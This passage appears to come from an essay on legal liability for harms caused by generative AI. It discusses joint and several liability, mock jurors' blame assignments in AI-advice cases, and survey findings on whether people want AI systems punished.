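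The rules for sharing liability can limit how much a victim loses when blame shifts between defendants. Under separate liability, each defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect everything the defendants owe from either of them, so she loses nothing if blame shifts from the company to a user who cannot pay. This rule does not help when blame shifts to the victim. Nguyen and colleagues recommend it for organisations and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI, though they acknowledge that it could burden small companies.

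They also tested whether jurors would adjust their findings once they knew the financial consequences, and few did. Of 258 judgements by participants who learned about a rule with a sharp threshold, 10 crossed that threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. One participant raised the company's fault from 10% to exactly 51%, the point at which it would have to pay for everyone, and justified this with an assumption that was not in the case.

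None of the four cases involved a court or a clinic. The closest was the weight-loss plan, which a user got from an AI and passed to a friend with kidney problems. The AI had recommended seeing a doctor, and fewer than 10% of judgements assigned the AI any fault. A patient whose scan is misread has not ignored such a warning, so jurors would have little reason to shift blame to the patient. The doctor would be in the user's position and might be blamed for the AI's share of the fault as well as their own. This is a guess, but it would add to the liability risk that mock jurors already pose to radiologists who contradict a correct AI. Judges would not share this risk, because they would not face a verdict.

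### The wish to punish AI

Jurors may still feel that the software deserves punishment. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, asked 3,315 Americans about harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a human. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average rating of how much the wrongdoer deserved punishment was 1.42 for an AI or robot and 2.41 for a human. Yet on a scale from −2 to 2, participants tended to disagree that punishing a machine would deliver retribution (−0.89) or deter it from future offences (−0.75). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need to pay compensation.

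People's wish to punish machines probably conflicts less with their beliefs about whether punishment would work than Lima and colleagues suggest. Participants who expected punishment to deter machines or deliver retribution also wanted more of it, so their views were partly consistent. On average, participants also thought that a machine could learn from its wrongdoing (0.55), and some may have understood "punishment" as retraining it or switching it off. A hospital or developer can do either without making the software a legal person.

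Participants in the experiment also held a human supervisor more responsible when the description called the machine "supervised by a human" rather than "completely autonomous". That is fair if the supervisor could have intervened, but jurors who hear only that a radiologist supervised the software may not ask whether she could have.
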